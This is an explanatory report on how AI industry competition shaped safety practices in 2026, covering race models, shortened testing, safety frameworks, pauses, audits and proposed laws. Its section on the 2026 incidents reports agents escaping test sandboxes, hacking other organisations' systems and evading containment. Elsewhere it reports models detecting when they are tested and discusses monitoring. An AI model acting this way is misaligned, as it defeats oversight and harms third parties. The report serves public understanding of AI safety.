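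Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, a greater danger does not make restraint more likely. Suppose each side loses 100 in a disaster, which is 20% likely whichever side deploys first. If there is no disaster, the first side gains 50 and the second gets nothing. Deploying first is then worth 20 on average (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100) and coming second is worth −20. If each side instead loses 1,000 in a disaster, the values are −160 and −200. Deploying first is still better by 40, because each side's expected loss from a disaster is the same whether it deploys first or second. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which both sides rationally deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

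The cancellation holds only if waiting has no effect on the chance of disaster. Suppose instead that when one side waits, the other takes more care, and the chance falls to 5%. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, waiting is worth −50, while deploying first is still worth −160. Tan's assumption is reasonable if the rival is about to deploy whatever happens, but much less convincing years earlier, while both sides can still slow down. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the time before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

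Tan also proposes two ways to get out of the suicide region. The first is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, which adds a cost that doesn't cancel out because the other side doesn't bear it. Liability would have to deter unsafe deployment beforehand, since an existential disaster might leave nobody to collect damages. The second is to share the winner's gains with the loser, which reduces the reason to be first and, in the simplified game above, is the same as lowering W.

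In a stag hunt, a wrong belief about the rival is enough to start a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) urge the United States not to provoke a race with China, which they don't think is committed to racing yet.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine how much two firms must trust each other to stop racing. In this earlier model, the firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who never will. A rational firm would rather stop if the other does too. If trust is low, they always race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

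Better monitoring doesn't always help in this model. A firm that would quickly see its rival stop has a reason to let the rival go first, because its own technology stays ahead while it waits. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make an immediate stop by both firms impossible. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is even faster, so that the rival sees the stop and follows almost at once.

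## What competition does to safety work

In the formal models, developers that fear losing take fewer precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says real developers face the same temptation. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. The report gives no estimate of how much safety the industry has lost this way.

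Evidence that rivalry weakened safety has to show both that a company took less care and that it did so because of a rival. In most public cases, the evidence shows only one of these.

### Less time to test

Before releasing a model, a developer checks whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computers, and whether users can get around its safeguards. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days for this work, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called the change reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and that it used automated tools and tested near-final models.

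Testing has also sped up for a technical reason. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that reasoning methods let the company improve models with less new training, so it releases them more often and needs automated tests that can keep up. A few days of automated tests may cover more than weeks of manual work did in 2023, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to look for. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes a good result less reassuring.

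In a 2026 memo that WIRED obtained, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, confirmed to staff that release cycles had "come down greatly" and said the company was training models "at a much faster cadence". The memo is better evidence than anonymous complaints, but Chen doesn't blame rivals in the quoted passage. The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is more suggestive of competitive pressure, because it came the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to TechYes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, an employee told The Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

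It is therefore fairly clear that OpenAI shortened its testing, but the case that it did so because of rivals depends mostly on timing and on the opinions of people who worked there.

### Compute and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to Superalignment, a new team that would study how to control AI much smarter than people. The team never got that compute, according to a Fortune report cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, and that October it also disbanded the team of Miles Brundage, its adviser on AGI readiness.

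Competition had a clearer role in a later reallocation of resources. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, Criddle (2026) reports that ten current and former employees described OpenAI moving resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. The company was responding to stiff competition from Google and Anthropic. This is only indirect evidence about safety, because the resources came from long-term research in general.

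OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team in 2026, and its heads of safety systems and ethics left within weeks of each other, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. This structure could involve safety staff earlier in a model's development, but it makes them less independent of the people trying to improve capabilities.

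Yet OpenAI has also begun to spend far more compute on one kind of safety work. Since the summer's incidents, automated monitors have checked what its stronger models do during training and testing whenever they use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost at roughly 20% of the compute that the monitored models use to generate their output. With a fixed number of chips, the company can then run about a sixth less of this work:

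1 / 1.2 = 0.83

A Google DeepMind researcher guessed that research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.7. On that assumption, monitoring would slow a company's research by about 12% if all its compute went to monitored work. The real slowdown should be smaller because much of the compute goes to other things. A rival that doesn't monitor its models avoids this slowdown.

Outsiders can't compare how much companies spend on safety, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its compute.

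### Using models before assessing them

A new model can speed up research as soon as its developer's staff start using it, so every week of assessment before internal use delays that gain. Skipping the assessment is risky because the model may have access to the company's code and computers, and nobody outside the company can see what it does there.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers some internal use, including agents that substantially advance the frontier. But in August 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires a safety review before staff can use a model for practical work and another before release.

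Less is known about Anthropic. Congressman Greg Casar asked the company how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. He later complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic hadn't answered (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

OpenAI's admission shows a gap in its monitoring, but competition may not have caused it. Even a company without rivals would have a reason to save the compute.

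### Safety rules that mention competitors

Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These largely voluntary policies set out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made some of their safeguards depend on what other companies do.

OpenAI's framework says the company may relax its own requirements for a particular kind of danger if another developer releases a model that is highly dangerous in that way without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's and share evidence that they are.

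If two companies both had this rule, they couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose a rival releases a model with weak safeguards and OpenAI lowers its own to just above that level. The rival can't then cite OpenAI as a reason to go lower, because OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger. But if a third company without such a rule released a model with even weaker safeguards, both could lower theirs further.

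The requirement not to increase overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous model is available, each additional company can argue that its own adds little, even if the additions together are large. The framework separately allows OpenAI's safety advisers to consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, without having to announce it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the competitor clause when OpenAI introduced it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

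In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise in February 2026. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

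Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the April 2026 version, the company argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It therefore says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations by itself, but promises to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, allows the company to take less care when a rival is careless.

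The difference between what Anthropic recommends for AI developers and what it plans to do itself already matters, because the company has now met its threshold for dramatically faster research. At that threshold, its April policy recommends that developers protect their models even against top-tier states. That would probably take security at about level four of five, while AI companies are usually thought to be at level two or three. Anthropic itself plans to attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish externally reviewed risk reports.

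Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of competition loosening a safety rule, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. The rewrite is weaker evidence that Anthropic became less careful in practice. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of its employees, notes that earlier versions already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead. The company can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

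The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society much less good if only one company adopts them. Whether DeepMind follows the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. Like Anthropic's policy, the framework reflects a limit on what one company can achieve. But if every developer waits for the others, none has to be the first to adopt the safeguards.

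### Whether haste caused the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in a test of hacking ability had gained unintended access to the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Business Standard reported that an Anthropic review then found three cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September, and Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

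Technical mistakes and the models' own behaviour are enough to explain these incidents, and a developer in no hurry could have made the same mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests in which models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. OpenAI had given its models fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure their full abilities, and the models got around the controls meant to contain them. The company acknowledged that its safety assumptions hadn't been strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

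Haste might still explain why nobody caught them in time. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework, cited an incident with a swarm of its agents as an example of what a fast-moving culture can cause. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. When it tightened its research environments after the Hugging Face incident, the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Leaving that work until then had therefore saved time, which gives a hurried company a motive to put it off, but this doesn't show that OpenAI did so for that reason.

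Four competitors had similar incidents, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the companies share both the commercial pressure and the technical problem. Better evidence would be a record of a manager rejecting a proposal for stricter isolation because of a launch date, but no such record is public. Casar asked Anthropic for its logs and didn't get them, but they would mainly show what the models did, not why the company left the gap.

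Competition could also have contributed even if every team followed its procedures. If it improves models' hacking abilities faster than companies can improve their containment, accidents become more likely.

### What departing staff said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, four months after joining from OpenAI. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

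Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race may skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought colleagues were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing ahead. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which probably cost him a lot of money, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. His account is good evidence of how rivalry affects people's reasoning inside the company. It is also slight evidence that Anthropic had not already compromised safety, although four months is a short time to observe.

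Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic, warned that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. His claim is hard to check while the companies keep the figures private.

Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Their statements could embarrass their employer, which makes them more credible. They confirm the motive for hurrying, but neither researcher described a particular safeguard that Anthropic had dropped to beat a rival.

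### How competition can improve safety

Competition rewards the kinds of safety that customers notice. An agent that deletes a client's files or leaks its data will lose business to one that doesn't. Nolan reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic argue that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. But when these models depart from what users want, the consequences can be worse.

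Customers have less reason to pay for precautions that protect other people than for ones that protect themselves. A business choosing a coding agent gains little if the model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because much of the harm from AI can fall on people who neither made nor bought it.

Insurers could correct some of this by charging careless developers more, as they do with factories that have poor fire protection. To set a price, they need to know how often accidents happen and who would have to pay. Bengio and colleagues find that legal liability for AI is still unclear and that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell which precautions work. There is little evidence that insurance has changed how developers build frontier models.

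Companies' voluntary safety frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. A law that binds every developer reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful. OpenAI now has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses compute thresholds set in law and covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act.

Rivals also copy one another's safety practices. OpenAI's 2025 framework cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta's framework as an influence on its criteria for which dangers to track. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its guidelines for model behaviour around five values, a move that echoes Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. However, companies can copy a document more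 easily than an expensive precaution, and they can also copy weaker rules.

Some companies have made commercial sacrifices by holding models back despite the competition. In August OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It later also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and said that its new requirements were slowing releases. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay the next model. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it had slowed down.

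## Attempts to slow down together

OpenAI announced the first pause of 2026 on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company stopped some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The pause covered part of its reinforcement learning and was due to last two weeks. It applied only to OpenAI, which alone decided when to end it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that, when researchers tested Astra, the model detected about half the time that it was being tested. The researchers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

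Some people already wanted the whole industry to slow down, and an open letter had called for preparations to "pace the frontier", which means advancing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how the Hugging Face incident then alarmed many more people. By 9 September OpenAI itself wanted someone to slow the race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a joint voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting. OpenAI was so short of compute that week that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A training pause frees some chips for customers, so OpenAI would have had less to lose from one than usual.

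OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. On 28 September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing any run of reinforcement learning. That would make pausing for safety checks a routine part of training, though OpenAI would still write and judge its own documents.

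### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had given them. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

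Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compared experimenting on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on alignment.

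He proposed three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first. In that step, the company would give outside evaluators such as METR the same continuing access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

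Altman agreed that pacing was needed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Hassabis also supported the plan. In their replies, Altman, Musk and Hassabis did not promise to train more slowly.

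Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model can prevent misuse, but it doesn't slow research if the company's staff can use the model to build the next one. It also makes the company's progress harder for rivals to see.

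### An accord about audits

On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls on what models can do, including measures to prevent unintended hacking;
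- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness.

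The companies agreed to a set of deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each must, among other things, form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline without slowing the training of its next model.

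### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's answer

Anthropic was the first of the six to announce a delay to pretraining. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, except for safety work.

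*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". It asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, pace frontier development, and limit how fast AI builds its own successors. Under that limit, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

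Waiting costs less time than it appears to, because researchers can keep working with the previous model:

time lost = waiting period × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back 2.3 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back 10 to 15. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the losses rise to seven days and 30 to 45 days. The wait therefore slows research more as AI becomes more useful for it, which is when Amodei wants the slowdown to work. If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait would also limit the sequence to about six models a year.

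OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They wrote that the criteria for passing the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

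OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which comes from the loss figures it published in November:

perplexity = e^loss

GPT-4's loss of 0.91 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, meaning the model was typically as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. The internal model with a loss of 0.76 had a perplexity of about 2.1. Like loss, perplexity does not capture gains from reasoning, so a limit on it alone would not have covered most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki has acknowledged this weakness and said that perplexity is also hard to compare between developers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations.

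OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman called it a "high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. However, he wants the law to set the rules, while OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among developers.

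| Step in 2026 | Who has committed to it | What it limits | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluators, from 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Nothing directly | The evaluators |
| Pause of 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI |
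| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies | No limit on speed | Auditors that each company hires |
| Pretraining delay, 30 November | Anthropic | The start of one training run, by at least six weeks | Anthropic |
| 14-day wait, 30 November | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models in capabilities research | Anthropic |
| Capability limits proposed 30 November | Nobody yet | How capable models may become | Undecided |

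### How much time this has bought

Competitors kept releasing better models throughout these pauses. During OpenAI's second pause, SpaceX released Grok 4.7 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Meta launched Muse Wonder in October, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 three weeks before announcing its delay. These releases don't show how fast the companies were training new models, because the companies had finished much of the work on them earlier.

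In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. This is a forecast, but such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and experiments normally take most of a developer's compute. Anthropic can also use the reserved chips for other work until January, and its rivals are carrying on.

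Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because a delay can erase a large part of one company's lead without postponing the first dangerous model by much, since a rival may build it instead.

Anthropic also made a longer commercial sacrifice by holding Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that the delay probably gave up a significant chunk of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But selected partners were using the model by April, and Anthropic's own researchers presumably could too, so the delay slowed sales more than research.

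The formal models also give little reason to think that one company's restraint, or audits alone, would help much. In Gan's model, rivals keep racing when one laboratory holds back, and laboratories offset part of any extra safety work by going faster.

These models leave out the possibility that one company's safety practices might spread to its rivals. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in it. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators shows that a practice can spread quickly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example draws others into the race for capabilities as well as the race for safety. So far, rivals have copied the use of evaluators but not the delay, which would be a greater sacrifice.

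### Checking what happens inside a company

OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Rivals have no reason to respond to a pause they can't see, and the first company has no reason to continue its pause if they can't show that they have paused too.

Anthropic's delay illustrates the problem. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic did report a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the delay is probably real, though its length and purpose are harder to confirm.

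Embedded evaluators with access to the records of what runs on Anthropic's chips could check when a large training run began and whether staff used a new model during its first 14 days. It would be harder to judge what the staff used it for. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for research, and for now Anthropic decides how to classify such work.

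The evaluators would also need broad access, and Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them all the access an employee has. He attributes this to expense, inconvenience and the companies' need to protect their intellectual property. The more evaluators know about how a company works, the more damage a leak would do. A rival also has to decide whether to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the evidence, as readers of METR's redacted report had to.

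### Antitrust law

A company can lawfully slow down by itself, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one.

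On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. An agreement to hold back better models could harm customers much as an agreement to restrict production does, by giving them less for their money. But courts generally require evidence of an agreement beyond similar statements or behaviour, and the companies kept releasing models, so the public record seems to support the claim only weakly. The lawsuit could still make the companies more cautious about discussing training schedules, because even a case they win takes time and exposes internal documents.

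In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust*, which reports antitrust experts' views on an exemption. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could identify information that companies may safely share, such as reports of dangerous behaviour. It would offer less protection to a pact to delay training, because private plaintiffs could still sue and a later government could withdraw the guidance.

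Audits largely avoid this problem because each company can hire an auditor without agreeing with other companies on how fast to develop AI. A law limiting that speed would avoid it too, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

### China, Trump and Huang

Amodei puts the lead of American developers over Chinese ones at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. By his figures, a six-week delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The loss may be smaller, because followers have less to copy if the leaders slow down.

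Amodei wants to keep the American lead over China as large as possible while slowing down. He supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with better protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He considers an agreement on a global pause "unlikely", TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reported. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, which would leave more room for caution.

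The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper ignored the dangers he described, but the chip restrictions that could make a slowdown acceptable in Washington do give Beijing a reason to reject one. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline won't limit either country's progress, but it could give them some practice in exchanging information.

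Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. An antitrust waiver, a federal speed limit or an agreement with China is unlikely without his support while he is president, though Congress could override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has criticized Amodei for longer. In Paris in June 2025, he told reporters that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying so. Huang argued for developing AI in the open. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in speed, because it sells more chips when developers train larger models. Huang signed the White House accord, which doesn't restrict Nvidia.

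### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Huang's accusation is a version of the common charge that the leading companies want rules that would keep others out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams help those companies shut out competitors. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop a model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, starts from a similar suspicion but wants more regulation. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down, and asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

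The timing suits Anthropic. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so no one can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay, but investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic would also keep its lead for longer if every developer had to slow down equally.

Part of Amodei's reply is in the details of the law he wants. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company that mainly wanted protection from rivals and regulators would have good reason to ask for the opposite on both points. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which largely answers Karpf.

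The charge that rules favour the leaders is stronger against audits and embedded evaluators than against waiting periods. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier, like Anthropic's 14 days, slows whoever is in front and leaves followers free to catch up. Audits and embedded evaluators have a fixed cost, which favours rich companies. If they cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.02% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but over five years it would consume a tenth of AMI Labs' seed round, if the rules covered a company of that kind. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to developers above a certain level of compute or capability.

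### What binding rules would add

A law can apply to every developer in a country at once, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a domestic rival that refuses to slow down. It can also punish false reports and give inspectors a right of access that companies can't withdraw. The White House accord does none of this, though its signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn its measures into law "over time".

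*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by 4 December. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on speed would depend on how often the regulator blocked a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This could give testers more time, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company from using the finished model to build the next one.

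The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start until 18 months after passage. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would have started in mid-2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

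Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A company might risk a fine of 3%, about 11 days of revenue, if it expected a two-month lead to bring in much more, so the power to keep a model out of Europe is probably the greater deterrent.

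The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Commission could punish a company for how it sells a model in Europe but would have much less power over how it trains and tests the model beforehand.
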